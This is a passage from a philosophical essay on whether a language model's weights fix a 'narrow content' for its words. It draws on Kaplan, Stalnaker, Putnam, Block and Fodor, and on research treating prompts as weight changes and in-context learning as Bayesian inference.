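The table assumes that the model follows the added line. Suppose another model, with weights V, reads p1 but still uses "Monday" for the day after Sunday, telling a member of staff that Monday comes before Tuesday. The firm's usage could settle what "Monday" means in the reply anyway, just as Burge's patient has beliefs about arthritis despite misunderstanding the word, because he belongs to a community that uses it correctly. On that view, a change from W to V alters which sentences the model writes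 but not what they mean in the firm's offices. Someone who thinks content depends on how the individual model uses a word will give the weights a larger role, and say that the lower row for V should copy the upper one, so V and W fix different functions.

### The diagonal proposition

The four truth-values above are those the sentence has on the day the model writes it. We can also take what the sentence expressed on one day and evaluate it in a different possible situation. In *Assertion Revisited*, Stalnaker explains a method for doing this that he first used in the 1970s. The rows of his tables are situations in which an utterance might occur, and the columns are situations in which we evaluate what it expressed. Suppose the model receives the input text p0 in both situations i and j, but runs on 7 December in i and on 9 December in j.

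| "Today is Monday", with p0 | Evaluated in i | Evaluated in j |
|---|---|---|
| Written in i (7 December) | **true** | true |
| Written in j (9 December) | false | **false** |

The truth-value stays the same within each row, because 7 December 2026 is a Monday whatever day somebody runs the model. Stalnaker finds this pattern in "Hesperus is Phosphorus". Hesperus and Phosphorus are old names for Venus as seen in the evening and in the morning, so the sentence expresses something that could not have been false. In a world where two different bodies appeared at those times, people who used the same words would have expressed something that could not have been true.

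An employee who has just come back from holiday and lost track of the days learns from the sentence that it is Monday now. Neither row describes this. She could have found out from any calendar that 7 December is a Monday. The *diagonal proposition*, which runs from the top left of the table to the bottom right, captures what she learns. Stalnaker defines it as the proposition that is true in a situation if and only if what the utterance expresses in that situation is true there. Here it is true in i and false in j, so it is the proposition that the model wrote the sentence on a Monday.

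Suppose a visitor sees the reply on a screen and doesn't know whether the assistant follows the firm's slang. There are four situations to consider, one for each combination of input text and date, and the diagonal of the larger table consists of the four truth-values in the content table above. The resulting proposition is that either the assistant uses "Monday" in the ordinary way and it is Monday, or it follows the slang and it is Wednesday. The visitor therefore learns much less from the reply than the staff do. Stalnaker gives a similar example about people. A policeman tells a driver that his licence requires glasses, and the driver answers "I've got contacts." The policeman replies that he doesn't care who the driver knows. He heard every word correctly but assigned the wrong content to the sentence. A reader who can't see the system prompt could make the same mistake with any word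 in the reply.

The training history can vary too. The Stanford Encyclopedia describes three possible contexts in which Oscar looks at a beaker and thinks that it contains water. In the first, he acquired his "water"-thoughts from XYZ and the beaker holds XYZ. In the second, he acquired them from H2O and the beaker holds H2O. In the third, he acquired them from H2O, but the beaker holds sulphuric acid. In the first context, the content of his thought is that the beaker contains XYZ, and in the other two it is that the beaker contains H2O. The diagonal proposition is true in the first two contexts and false in the third. If two models have identical weights, but one was trained on Earth and the other on Twin Earth, their sentences "The beaker contains water" differ in content but share a diagonal proposition, which is roughly that the beaker holds whatever liquid the writers of the training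 text called "water".

Critics of narrow content objected that a function from contexts to contents has no truth conditions, but a diagonal proposition does have them. The Stanford Encyclopedia adds that the proposition has truth-values only in situations where the thought exists, which raises the problem of what has to stay the same for it to count as the same thought. For a language model the problem has an easy answer, since we can keep the weights, the input text and the sentence exactly the same. But this fixes the input text as well as the weights, so the proposition the employee learned belongs to the model running on p0. If p1 replaces p0, the diagonal proposition is that the model wrote the sentence on a Wednesday.

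Stalnaker also warns against treating every such table as a table of characters, because the order of explanation can differ. We can explain why "I am flying to Canberra tomorrow" has the content it has on a given occasion by giving the sentence's character and saying who uttered it and when. For "Hesperus is Phosphorus", we first have to work out what the sentence would express in each situation, and the table then records the results. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Two-Dimensional Semantics* calls Stalnaker's approach "metasemantic" and classes it as a theory of ad hoc language use, not of literal meaning.

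F_W partly explains contents and partly just records them. The step from d to a content is an explanation of Kaplan's kind, at least for "today". The step from h is a record, because we know that the Twin Earth history yields contents about XYZ only because we have already accepted Putnam's argument about what people there refer to. The step from p can be either. An explicit definition, such as the line in p1, explains why "Monday" has its new content. If the input text had only contained twenty sentences in which staff used "Monday" for Wednesday, we would first have to decide whether they were enough to change the word's meaning, and F_W would record that decision.

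### Where the fixed part ends

So far we have treated the weights as the fixed part and the input text as context. But once the model has read p1, its hidden states differ from those it would have had with p0, and the software usually stores intermediate results for earlier tokens to avoid recomputing them. We could count this stored state as part of the thinker. The function would then take only a training history and a deployment setting as inputs, and its values would be those of F_W with p already filled in. In the firm example, each row of the table would belong to a different internal state.

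We could draw the boundary after any token. The input text is a sequence, so we can feed it to the function one token at a time, and each step leaves a function of the remaining input.

Fodor wanted narrow content to explain why duplicates behave alike, which favours the later boundary. If one copy of a model has read p0 and another has read p1, and we ask each which day comes after Monday, the first should answer Tuesday and the second Thursday. The copies have the same weights, so the weights alone can't explain the difference. The copies are also not exact internal duplicates partway through their runs, so the standard definition doesn't require them to have the same narrow content.

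If the stored hidden states count as part of the model, any narrow content might not survive the next sentence, because those states grow with every token, and none would outlast the conversation. A more serious problem is that the hidden states already depend on both the weights and the input text. Including them combines the two contributions that have to be separated to find how much of a word's meaning comes from the weights. For that purpose, the boundary should be drawn at the weights, even if a psychologist trying to predict the model's next answer would include the hidden states.

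### Input text as a change of weights

*Learning without training* (Dherin, Munn and colleagues, 2025) showed mathematically that context affects a layer in a way equivalent to changing the layer's weights. Perhaps, then, the firm's definition gives us a slightly different network, and we can still draw the line at the weights.

Their result concerns transformers, the family of networks that includes almost all current language models. A transformer layer, or block, has two stages. The attention stage mixes information from earlier tokens into the current token's vector, and it is the only stage where other tokens have any influence. The feed-forward stage then transforms the resulting vector, starting by multiplying it by a matrix. In this derivation only, W stands for that matrix, not for all the weights.

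Suppose the current token is "Monday" in an employee's question. Let a be the vector that comes out of the attention stage when the firm's definition is missing, and a + Δa the vector that comes out when the definition is there. The feed-forward stage then computes W(a + Δa). We want a change ΔW such that the altered matrix gives the same result without the definition:

W(a + Δa) = (W + ΔW)a

Multiplying out both sides and cancelling Wa leaves

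WΔa = ΔW a

One matrix that satisfies this is

ΔW = WΔa aᵀ / |a|²

where aᵀ is the vector a written as a row and |a|² is the sum of the squares of its entries. To check it, multiply by a. The product aᵀa equals |a|², which cancels the denominator and leaves WΔa, as required. The vector a must not be zero, or the fraction has no value.

This agrees with the formula that Dherin and colleagues prove, where a is the output of attention on the shortened text. They add that many other matrices would also work, but this one makes the smallest change to W, measured by the sum of the squared changes to its entries. It also has no effect on any vector at right angles to a. The simple version leaves out that a real transformer block also adds the vector from the attention stage directly to its output, bypassing W. To compensate, Dherin and colleagues change a second set of weights, the constants that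 the feed-forward stage adds at the end. With both changes, the result extends to a stack of blocks. In a test on a ten-layer transformer trained on simple regression problems, the outputs of the blocks with and without the context agreed to about one part in a million.

ΔW depends on a and Δa, which differ from one token to the next, so a ΔW computed for one token can give the wrong result for another. Take a matrix W with rows (1, 2) and (0, 1). For "Monday", let a be (1, 0) and let the definition add (0, 1). W applied to the sum, (1, 1), gives (3, 1). The formula gives a ΔW with rows (2, 0) and (1, 0), and W + ΔW applied to (1, 0) also gives (3, 1). Suppose the vector for "office" is (2, 1) and the definition doesn't affect it. The formula then gives a ΔW of zero, and the correct result is (4, 1), but the matrix altered for "Monday" gives (8, 3).

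A single change to the matrix could still work for both of these tokens. But when vectors have length two, that change also determines the effect on any third token, which would be right only by luck. Real vectors have thousands of entries, which leaves more room, but a long conversation has many tokens and a model has to handle any question that might come next. Dherin and colleagues conclude that for transformers in general, no single fixed change seems able to represent the context exactly. They also say that the hardware never runs the altered network. The real weights stay as they were, and the two networks are equivalent only in their output.

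Several of the same researchers extended the result to current designs in *Equivalence of Context and Parameter Updates in Modern Transformer Blocks* (Goldwaser, Munn and colleagues, 2025). The layers of Google's Gemma models lack the added constants, so the researchers changed two matrices and a set of scaling factors instead. They gave Gemma 3 a prompt that asked for a weather forecast for Mars from a slightly annoyed robot. They then removed the prompt, recalculated the weights for every new token, and obtained nearly the same probabilities, although the basic formula was unstable in low-precision arithmetic. But they could calculate the altered weights only after running the original model on the full prompt and recording the vectors at every layer, so those weights don't explain how the prompt has its effect. They also point out that infinitely many changes to the weights would give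 the same output, which makes it hard to regard any one of the altered networks as *the* network that the prompt produced.

A fixed change to the weights can still come close to reproducing an instruction's effect. In *Transmuting prompts into weights*, Mazzawi, Dherin and colleagues (2025) averaged over many examples to find one change to replace an instruction for every token. They tried it on the smallest of the Gemma 3 models that Goldwaser and colleagues had used. On adding or multiplying short lists of numbers, the altered model without the instruction and the original model with it both scored 100 per cent. On naming a country's capital, the altered model scored 47.6 per cent and the original 79.0. The closest test to the firm's "Monday" used invented dictionaries. The altered model answered perfectly for up to four entries and got 91 per cent right for thirty-two, while the original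 with the dictionary in its prompt still got everything right. However, accuracy fell sharply when the questions were worded differently from those the researchers used to calculate the change.

That last result matters because a redefinition should survive rewording. An employee who knows the slang can answer "Is the office open on Monday?" and also say how many days are between Monday and Friday. A change that works only for questions of one form has stored some answers but has probably not given "Monday" a new meaning.

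The equivalence therefore does not move the boundary. If we treated p1 as a change of weights, we would have a different network for each token, and the fixed part of the function would change even within a single sentence. The firm could make a lasting change to the weights, by further training or with a method like that of Mazzawi and colleagues. It would then have a new model with its own function, and if the change worked well enough, "Today is Monday" would be true on Wednesdays even with p0 as the input text.

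## Whether such a function is a kind of meaning

### Functions come cheap

Suppose the bank also has an office printer, and a clerk sends it a file containing the words "Closed today". The notice is about whichever day she prints it and puts it up. The printer doesn't change from day to day, so it fixes a function from files and occasions to contents, which we could write in the notation used for F_W. But we wouldn't conclude that the printer contributes to what the notice means.

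Stalnaker and others have raised this difficulty against narrow content in general. Given any theory of how surroundings help to settle content, every internal state determines a function from surroundings to contents, because we only have to leave the surroundings unspecified. Even a penny's internal make-up determines a function from surroundings to whether the penny is in somebody's pocket. So the existence of F_W follows from Kaplan's rule for "today" and Putnam's view of "water", and is not evidence of anything about W.

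In *Précis of narrow content*, a summary of their 2018 book, Yli-Vakkuri and Hawthorne (2020) define a content assignment as a function from thoughts to contents. An assignment is narrow if it never gives different contents to two thoughts that are alike in their internal qualities and in their relations to the rest of the thinker's inner life. A narrow assignment obviously exists, they say, since we could give every thought the same content. The debate becomes interesting only when we add a constraint, such as requiring that the contents explain behaviour, or that a thought's content settle whether the thought is true in the circumstances in which it occurs.

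Even the constraint about truth is easy to satisfy if "circumstances" can include enough. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy retells the case of Mirror Man, whose brain is perfectly symmetrical. Each half has a thought that he would express as "Kit is human", but the left one is about a person on his left and the right one is about a wax figure on his right. Because the two thoughts match internally, a narrow assignment must give them the same content, yet one is true and the other false. The world, the thinker and the time are the same for both, so the circumstances must include something more. Including the thought itself would solve the problem, but then we could give all thoughts a single content and let the circumstances account for every difference in truth-value, which would make the assignment useless.

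Language models come close to a real Mirror Man when one chip simultaneously processes identical questions about "my branch" from customers in two towns. The hidden states match, but the replies are about different buildings. One answer to the original case, which the Stanford Encyclopedia credits to Hattiangadi, is to count the two halves of the brain as two agents. That answer is easier to accept for the model because the two conversations are already separate threads. Sawyer (2020) objects in *The nature of content* that Yli-Vakkuri and Hawthorne fail to distinguish indexical thought from other thought. The distinction matters here too, since only the indexical phrase "my branch" changes its reference.

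The deployment setting d, which already includes the linguistic community, therefore also has to include which conversation a reply belongs to. If the community's usage settles what every word in a reply means, whatever model produced it, the model is in the same position as the printer. We can test this by changing only the weights while keeping the sentence, the input text and the setting the same. If the sentence's content never changes, F_W gives us no information about W.

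The Stanford Encyclopedia suggests another restriction, that only functions a mind can somehow compute could be the content of a mental state, so perhaps the algorithm matters more than the function. We have the whole algorithm for a language model, but it takes only one argument of F_W, the input text, since the deployment setting and the training history are not part of the computation.

### What stays the same from one context to another

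A function from contexts to contents tracks one state through different contexts, so we have to know what makes it the same state in each. Block and Stalnaker argued in 1999 that every likely answer fails. The Stanford Encyclopedia illustrates their reasoning with Oscar's belief that water is wet, treated as a sentence stored in his brain. If we hold only the sentence's form fixed, we have to include worlds in which it means that dogs have fur. Oscar's belief then comes out true in a world with no watery liquid, provided the dogs there are furry. If we hold its wide content fixed, we exclude Twin Oscar, whom narrow content was supposed to include. If we hold its narrow content fixed, we get the right worlds, but only by assuming the narrow content we were trying to find.

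Weights look like a better thing to hold fixed. A developer can check that two machines have the same weights by comparing the files digit by digit. One set of weights also runs in many actual settings, whereas we can only imagine Oscar in other surroundings.

However, the form of Oscar's stored sentence was exact too, and holding it fixed still gave the wrong contents. Weights do better because they fix much more than one sentence. A model with weights W will also write, in suitable conversations, that water falls from the sky, that people drink it and that it freezes in winter. Any ordinary training history that yields W must contain writers who used the word in those ways, and it is hard to read all of those uses as describing dogs. But we can still imagine a planet whose inhabitants wrote exactly our texts as a code about something else, and the same training there would produce the same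 weights. To exclude that planet, we would have to require that its writers meant something suitable by "water", which is the circular answer again.

One solution is to drop the requirement that the function cover every possible history. The Stanford Encyclopedia proposes treating narrowness as a matter of degree, or as relative to a set of possibilities. If we never consider Twin Earth, "water is wet" can count as a narrow content of Oscar's belief. This approach fits language models well because all the actual deployments of a model share one training history, so "water" has the same reference in all of them.

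The Twin Earth case is also harder to construct for a present-day model than for Oscar. The Stanford Encyclopedia contrasts him with an expert chemist, whose Twin Earth duplicate has beliefs explicitly about H2O and is wrong about what comes out of his taps. A model trained on chemistry books is closer to the chemist. If Twin Earth's chemists discovered XYZ and wrote about it, their texts would differ from ours, and so would the weights of a model trained on them. The names of individuals could still differ in reference. In Block's example, a teenager on Earth and her duplicate on Twin Earth both think "Michael Jackson struts", and each is thinking of the singer on her own planet. Two such planets could have the same chemistry, texts and weights.

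The reply to Block and Stalnaker therefore works for two of the three arguments of F_W, input text and deployment setting, because we know what to hold fixed from what people hold fixed in practice. It does not work for training history, where a model is in much the same position as Oscar.

We must also ask which part of the model has the content. The Stanford Encyclopedia compares asking for the narrow content of one of Oscar's beliefs to asking for the weight of "that thing over there" when the speaker might mean a dog, its leg or the cat beside it. The model's weights do not divide into beliefs, and no separate group of them need correspond to "water". But a reply consists of words, so we can restrict F_W to sentences that contain a given word. This is easier than separating the belief that water is wet from Oscar's other beliefs about water, although the result describes how the whole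 model treats the word, not a separate item inside the model.

### Truth conditions, and how to state the function

Fodor called his theory, "in a certain sense", a "no content" account of narrow content, in a passage that Stich quotes. The two Oscars beside the lake on Twin Earth show why. Both thought there was water there, and their thoughts had the same narrow content, but only one thought was true. Narrow content alone therefore cannot determine whether either thought is true.

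The same is true of Kaplan's character. "I am hungry now" has no truth-value until somebody utters it, but few people would deny that it has a meaning in English. Fodor also wrote that narrow content can be true or false *relative to a context*, and a character can be true or false only in that way. Someone who insists on truth conditions can use the diagonal proposition, which has them.

Block thinks the dispute over the word "content" is merely verbal. Fodor accused him of a "fallacy of subtraction", the assumption that a meaning without its relations to the world is still a meaning. Block agrees that subtraction can fail, since taking colour away from redness doesn't leave colourless redness. But he needs to claim only that narrow meaning is an aspect of meaning or helps to determine it. He says that excluding it from semantics because it is unlike ordinary meaning would be like excluding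 electrons from the study of matter because they aren't solid. This seems right for F_W as well. If the weights make a distinct contribution to what a reply means, we lose nothing by calling that contribution a determinant of meaning rather than a kind of meaning.

Fodor also worried that nobody can say what a narrow content is. English sentences have wide contents, so none of them seems to express the narrow content that the two Oscars share, which is neither that water is wet nor that XYZ is wet. He answered that we can still "sneak up on" it by mentioning the sentence "Water is wet".

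Stich, although a critic of narrow content, thought Fodor had conceded too much. He used square brackets to express narrow contents. A belief has the narrow content that [water is wet] if it has the ordinary content that water is wet, or if it belongs to an exact duplicate of somebody whose matching belief has that content. In his example, Southern Sam lives where people make pots of aluminium, and his duplicate, Northern Sam, lives where they make them of molybdenum and call it "aluminium". Each man's belief then has two bracketed contents, one for each metal, which is odd but harmless. The Stanford Encyclopedia reports a more damaging objection, that brackets give the same narrow content to any two beliefs with the same wide content. Oscar's belief that water is wet therefore gets the same narrow content as the chemist's, although the two men would reason from it quite differently.

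For a language model, we can state the function without brackets. The table for "Today is Monday" gave its values for two input texts and two dates, and one sentence covers the rule for "today". The table and the sentence describe the function without being synonymous with anything the model wrote, and the same is true of descriptions of characters. We explain "I" by saying that it refers to the speaker, yet "I might never have spoken" does not mean that the speaker might never have been the speaker. The weights file completely specifies how the model gets from input text to words. But it consists of billions of numbers that no one can read as a rule for "Monday", so the difficulty with F_W is understanding it.

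### A rule or a causal profile

A character is a rule that competent speakers know and can break. Suppose a model reads a date line giving 1 March and treats "tomorrow" as 2 March in nine replies out of ten, but as 3 March in the tenth. By the English rule, the tenth reply is a mistake. A description of the model's *causal profile*, meaning which outputs it produces in response to which inputs, shows only that it gives 3 March one time in ten. If F_W were merely such a profile, it would provide no standard for calling any reply mistaken.

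Block's *conceptual role semantics* faces the same problem. He identifies a word's narrow meaning with its role in inference and decision, leaving out its other causes and effects. For example, a symbol means "if … then" partly because someone who accepts "If Felix is a cat, Felix is an animal" and learns that Felix is a cat tends to conclude that he is an animal. But people also make bad inferences, and Block leaves open whether a word's role should include well-known fallacies, such as the gambler's fallacy, or only the inferences people ought to make.

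He can appeal to the second factor in his theory. Conceptual role covers only what is in the head, and a separate component, perhaps a causal theory of reference, covers relations to the world. Applied to F_W, this suggests that the standard for "tomorrow" comes from English, through the training history and the linguistic community. The model's tenth reply is wrong in the way that Burge's patient is wrong about arthritis. On this view, the weights don't supply the rule for "tomorrow", but they determine how reliably the model's replies conform to it.

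Reliable conformity can still be evidence of something like a speaker's knowledge. If the model's use of "tomorrow" changes to match when we change the date line, and it converts "last year" in an old notice to the correct year, its replies depend on the context in the way the rule requires, unlike a printer's output. Someone who thinks that knowing a rule requires consciously grasping it will not accept this as knowledge, but we usually rely on similar adjustments to judge that a child has learned "tomorrow".

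Piantadosi and Hill (2022) apply conceptual role to language models in *Meaning without reference in large language models*. In their example, the meaning of "postage stamp" depends on its links to paying, letters and delivery rather than on any list of physical features, since people can imagine stamps made of glass or bigger than a house. They argue that a model that has learned these links has acquired part of the meaning. They infer that we can't tell what a system means from its architecture, training data or training objective, and must look at how its internal states relate to one another.

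If they are right, some of what the weights contribute is a kind of meaning, not just a means of producing sentences. Their main evidence is that relations among models' word vectors resemble those in human judgements, for instance of colours, and that models succeed at tasks that require keeping concepts in the right relations. This supports the claim that models have such relations, but it can't show that having them is enough for meaning, which is what people who think reference is essential dispute. Internal states also depend on the input text, so the role of "Monday" may differ before and after the firm's definition.

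A role also differs from a function from contexts to contents. Block's narrow meaning determines the function but includes more. He uses the names "Cicero" and "Tully", which refer to one Roman orator. Suppose that the training text often mentions that Tully was Cicero. In nearly every history that would yield those weights, the two names refer to the same man, so F_W will hardly ever distinguish them. Yet the model may answer a question about Cicero and fail the same question about Tully, because the second name is rare. Voltolini (1997), in *Is Narrow Content the Same As Content of Narrow State Types Opaquely Taxonomized?*, reports that Fodor himself later described a further kind of content, which depends on a mental state's form and computational role, to explain why thoughts with the same truth conditions can lead to different behaviour.

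Stich makes this objection to narrow content in general. His alternative, *fat syntax*, classifies brain states by their causal relations to other states, to stimuli and to behaviour, without mentioning content. He imagines someone trustworthy telling both him and Helen Keller, who was deaf and blind, that there is a fat cat in the room. Both come to believe it, so their beliefs share a bracketed content. But many sights and sounds would lead him to that belief and could not lead her to it, so their beliefs differ in fat syntax. He argues that if the mind works like a computer, its laws will follow fat syntax, the finer classification.

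A close parallel is a pair of language models, one that reads only text and one that also accepts photographs. If told in words that there is a fat cat in the room, both can answer questions about it, but only the second can learn about the cat from a picture. Stich's classification is clearly more useful for predicting behaviour, and an engineer who wants to know what a model will do next does not need F_W. We need F_W to say how far the weights determine whether a reply is true. Fat syntax is not an account of truth, so it cannot replace F_W for this purpose.

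### When two models have the same function

Kenneth Taylor suggested to Stich that the Keller example fails if narrow content is a function, because her belief and Stich's might have different wide contents in some contexts, and then their functions would differ too. Stich answered that the same would probably hold for people who differ far less, so that "only doppelgangers will have thoughts with the same narrow content."

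This problem is acute for language models. Developers often round a model's weights to save memory, which slightly changes its probabilities for almost every input text. Training the same architecture twice from different random starting values produces much larger differences. F_W is also defined only for training histories that would have yielded W, so if another model has different weights V, F_V is defined for different histories. We therefore have to compare F_W(h) with F_V(h′), where h and h′ are the two models' own training histories, and we need a standard of sameness looser than identity.

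Hartry Field, as Block reports, defined sameness of conceptual role in terms of conditional probability. Two sentences share a role exactly when a thinker would find them equally probable whatever other sentence we take as given. Gilbert Harman objected that a thinker would need about a billion conditional probabilities for only thirty pieces of evidence (each can be present or absent, which makes 2³⁰ combinations). A model computes its probabilities on demand, so we could sample them. We would have to ask yes-or-no questions and compare the probabilities of "yes", because the probability that a model gives to a whole sentence also depends on its length and on how common its words are. But Field's condition is much too strict for comparing models, because a sentence would get a new meaning if rounding moved the probability of one answer from 0.91 to 0.90.

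We could instead require only that the two models' sentences have the same contents in the same circumstances. Rounding then makes no difference, as we want. But if the linguistic community determines contents, this standard is too loose, because Model V, which ignores the firm's definition of "Monday", matches W whenever it writes the same sentence, and so does a printer that copies out W's replies.

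A third standard is agreement on a chosen list of inferences. This runs into what Block calls the collateral information problem. If one model infers "dangerous" from "tiger" and another doesn't, it is unclear whether they mean different things by "tiger" or just disagree about tigers. The same question arises if they differ over whether a tiger is an animal. Block points out that a short list of inferences that look like matters of definition would give "cat" and "dog" the same meaning. A long list brings back the problem with exact sameness, because almost any difference of opinion becomes a difference of meaning.

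Comparing whole patterns of relations avoids choosing inferences one by one. Piantadosi and Hill cite Lample and colleagues (2017), who aligned word representations from models of different languages well enough to translate between them, without being told which words corresponded. So separately trained models can share a structure even if none of their numbers match. The match is approximate, though, and concerns the pretrained meanings of words, so it doesn't show that the two models would treat a redefinition of "Monday" alike.

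Block himself proposes replacing the choice between same and different meanings with degrees of similarity along many dimensions, much as decision theory replaced believing and not believing with degrees of belief. Something like this seems best for models, provided that we compare one word at a time on a stated range of input texts. W and V might agree on 98 of 100 ordinary questions about Monday but on only 10 of 100 questions that follow the firm's definition. Reporting the two numbers separately is better than averaging them to 54 per cent, which would not describe the agreement on either set of questions.

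If meanings can only be more or less similar, we can no longer count them. Suppose a developer updates a model ten times, and each version agrees with the one before on 98 of 100 questions. The last version may agree with the first on only 80. Each step looks too small to change what "Monday" means, so if we treat "very similar" as "the same", we have to say both that the meaning never changed and that it did. A developer who wants a yes-or-no answer can choose a threshold for agreement and compare every version with the first, but the threshold will depend on what the model is for.

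### What F_W would have to do to be informative

F_W is worth calling a kind of meaning, or even a determinant of meaning, only if it meets two conditions, and the printer meets neither. First, we must fix the list of facts that d may include before we look at the replies. Otherwise we can explain any change in truth-value by adding another fact to the setting. Second, some change of weights, with everything else held the same, must change the content of a sentence, or at least whether the sentence conforms to the rules that give it its content.

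The function should also give contents for input texts that nobody has tried yet, not just record what we decide about each text. A rule such as "the model follows any explicit definition in its system prompt" is informative because it could turn out to be false.

Finally, the weights must exclude some meanings. Suppose that for every word and every possible meaning, some input text would give the word that meaning. The weights would still determine which text produces which meaning, but knowing F_W(h) would not help us predict what the model means by "Monday" until we had read the prompt. Anyone who says that a model's weights give its words a meaning presumably thinks that some meanings of "Monday" are harder to produce than others, and that a few may be impossible to produce.

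## In-context learning as selection among meanings the weights allow

In one theory of in-context learning, the examples in a prompt are evidence about which of several candidate meanings a word has. An improbable meaning needs more examples, so the theory provides a measure of how hard it is to give a word a particular meaning through a prompt.

### Examples as evidence

The theory treats in-context learning as *Bayesian* inference. Bayesian inference starts with a probability for each hypothesis, called its *prior*, and multiplies it by the *likelihood*, which is how probable the evidence would be if that hypothesis were true. The products, rescaled to add up to one, are the hypotheses' *posterior* probabilities. According to the survey *The Mystery of In-Context Learning* (2023), Xie, Liang and colleagues were the first to explain in-context learning this way, in *An Explanation of In-context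 Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference* (2021).

Their hypotheses are "concepts", patterns that run through a whole document. Biographies in an encyclopaedia, for example, tend to give a name, then a nationality, then an occupation. To predict the next word well, a model has to infer from the opening sentences which pattern the document follows. Suppose a prompt contains "Albert Einstein was German" and "Mahatma Gandhi was Indian" and ends with "Marie Curie was". No biography switches from Einstein to Gandhi like this, so the prompt is unlikely given the training data. But the pattern that links names to nationalities still explains it better than other patterns do, and GPT-3 ranks "Polish" as the most probable next word.

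Xie and colleagues proved that as examples accumulate, the right concept comes to determine the prediction, if it was among the concepts behind the training text and the other concepts are different enough from it. Their proof assumes that a simple random process generated the training documents and that the model has learned their distribution perfectly, and their experiments used small synthetic datasets. *What Bayesian Updating Presupposes* (2026) rightly warns that the theorem does not cover arbitrary prompts in ordinary language.

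### A swapped meaning that wins after five examples

Suppose the bank uses a model to sort customers' comments, and the prompt includes examples in which staff have labelled complaints "positive" and compliments "negative". The model has two candidate meanings for these labels, the ordinary one and the swapped one. Suppose training has given the ordinary meaning a prior of 0.999 and the swapped meaning 0.001, and that staff pick the wrong label one time in five, whichever meaning they have in mind. If one example labels the comment "The queue took an hour" as "positive", that label has a probability of 0.8 under the swapped meaning and 0.2 under the ordinary one, so the example favours the swapped meaning by four to one.

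The odds start at 1 to 999, and each such example multiplies the left-hand number by four.

| Examples | Odds, swapped to ordinary | Probability of the swapped meaning |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 to 999 | 0.001 |
| 1 | 4 to 999 | 0.004 |
| 4 | 256 to 999 | 0.204 |
| 5 | 1,024 to 999 | 0.506 |
| 6 | 4,096 to 999 | 0.804 |
| 10 | 1,048,576 to 999 | 0.999 |

The ordinary meaning is still more probable after four examples, and the swapped meaning is slightly more probable after five. Each example is equally strong evidence for the swap, but the first raises its probability by 0.003 and the fifth by 0.3, so the model's behaviour would seem to switch suddenly. After five examples, its predictions mix the two meanings almost equally, so it would label a new complaint nearly at random.

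The swap would need ten examples to take the lead if its prior were one in a million, but no number of examples would be enough if its prior were zero, because multiplying zero by four gives zero.

On this account, the weights supply the candidate meanings, their starting odds and how much each piece of evidence counts, and the evidence comes from the input text. In the notation for F_W, the weights determine how probable each candidate role for "positive" becomes once we fill in p. They don't determine what the candidates refer to, as the example of the models trained on Earth and Twin Earth showed. *What Bayesian Updating Presupposes* makes the related point that a match with Bayesian predictions does not show that a model has acquired the content people see in the task.

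### Tests on trained models

Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, fitted a formula of this kind to existing language models. Leaving out a term for direct changes to the hidden states, it is

log odds = b + γN^(1−α)

where N is the number of examples, b is the logarithm of the starting odds, γ is the force of the evidence and α discounts later examples. If α is zero, each example counts equally, as in the bank's case. They found that evidence accumulates more slowly than that. If α were 0.5, for instance, the evidence would grow with the square root of N, and the swap at the bank would need twenty-five examples instead of five.

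One of their tests used sentences from financial news, with the labels "positive", "neutral" and "negative" rearranged. The formula's predictions correlated at 0.96 with the model's average behaviour on data not used to fit it. The model needed many more examples to adopt the rearranged labels than to learn the other tasks, in which it answered yes-or-no questions as a person with a certain trait would. On those yes-or-no tasks, a 70-billion-parameter model switched after only a few examples, while smaller models often needed more. So different models' weights seem to set different starting odds, or to make each example count for a different amount. But the researchers chose tasks they expected models to master within 128 examples, so their results can't show whether any meaning has a prior of zero.

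A stricter test is whether a model gives evidence the right weight. Suppose two people start with no idea of a coin's bias, and one sees one head in two tosses while the other sees twenty in forty. Both should put the chance of heads at 0.5, but after one more head the first should move to 0.6 and the second only to about 0.51. *Same Answer, Different Future* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026) uses this difference to estimate how many tosses a model's prediction reflects. The paper tests nine models, with 8 to 397 billion parameters, on the results of 64 tosses, given either as a full record or as totals. An ideal reasoner's prediction would reflect all 64 in both cases. The models' predictions reflected between 20 and 53 tosses with the full record and between 9 and 151 with the totals, and the largest models came no closer to 64 than the smallest. When the models first wrote out the counts in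 their reasoning, the estimates were between 58 and 67 for both forms.

Although these were coin tosses rather than redefinitions, they cast doubt on the fixed ratio of four to one. An example's effect may depend on how the prompt presents it as well as on what it shows. If so, the weights would still fix the function, but nobody could state it as a short list of priors and ratios. *Learning Source Structure* (2026) reports another departure from the Bayesian ideal. When the order of observations doesn't matter, a Bayesian's current prediction must equal the average of the predictions it expects to make after the next observation. Researchers who checked this in language models in 2024 found violations.

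Krishna Kumar (2025), in *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning*, concludes that examples cannot change what labels mean for models of 1 to 12 billion parameters. The study gave eight such models up to eight examples with swapped labels. Its main measure cannot support the conclusion, because it counts only answers that match both the true label and the swapped one, which no answer can do. A more informative result is that Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct followed the swap about 52 per cent of the time on film reviews, but this has at least three possible explanations. The odds may be close to even, so that further examples would complete the switch. The model may have treated the labels as random, or the swap may have a prior of zero and the examples only disturbed the model's usual answers. *Understanding In-Context Learning Beyond Transformers* (2025) reports that models with as few as 1.2 billion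 parameters did learn tasks with swapped labels, which counts against the third explanation as a general rule.

### A list of candidates or a continuous range

There can be many candidates. Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, trained small transformers on tasks that included predicting the next ball in a sequence drawn from an urn. Each urn had its own mixture of colours. They compared the models with two ideal Bayesian predictors, a *memorizing* one that considers only the urns that occurred in training and a *generalizing* one that considers every possible mixture.

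Suppose training used only two urns, one with 90 per cent red balls and one with 10 per cent, and a new sequence contains seven red balls out of ten. The memorizing predictor assigns nearly all its probability to the first urn, so it gives the next ball a 0.90 chance of being red. The generalizing predictor, if it starts by treating all mixtures as equally likely, gives 8/12, or about 0.67. After 700 red balls in a thousand, the generalizing predictor gives 0.70, but the memorizing predictor still gives 0.90 because it assigns zero prior probability to an urn with 70 per cent red balls.

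Transformers trained on few urns behaved like the memorizing predictor, and those trained on many behaved like the generalizing one. With an intermediate number of urns, models first generalized and then switched to memorizing as training continued. A formula with three adjustable numbers predicted this behaviour closely, although the models were tiny and the tasks artificial.

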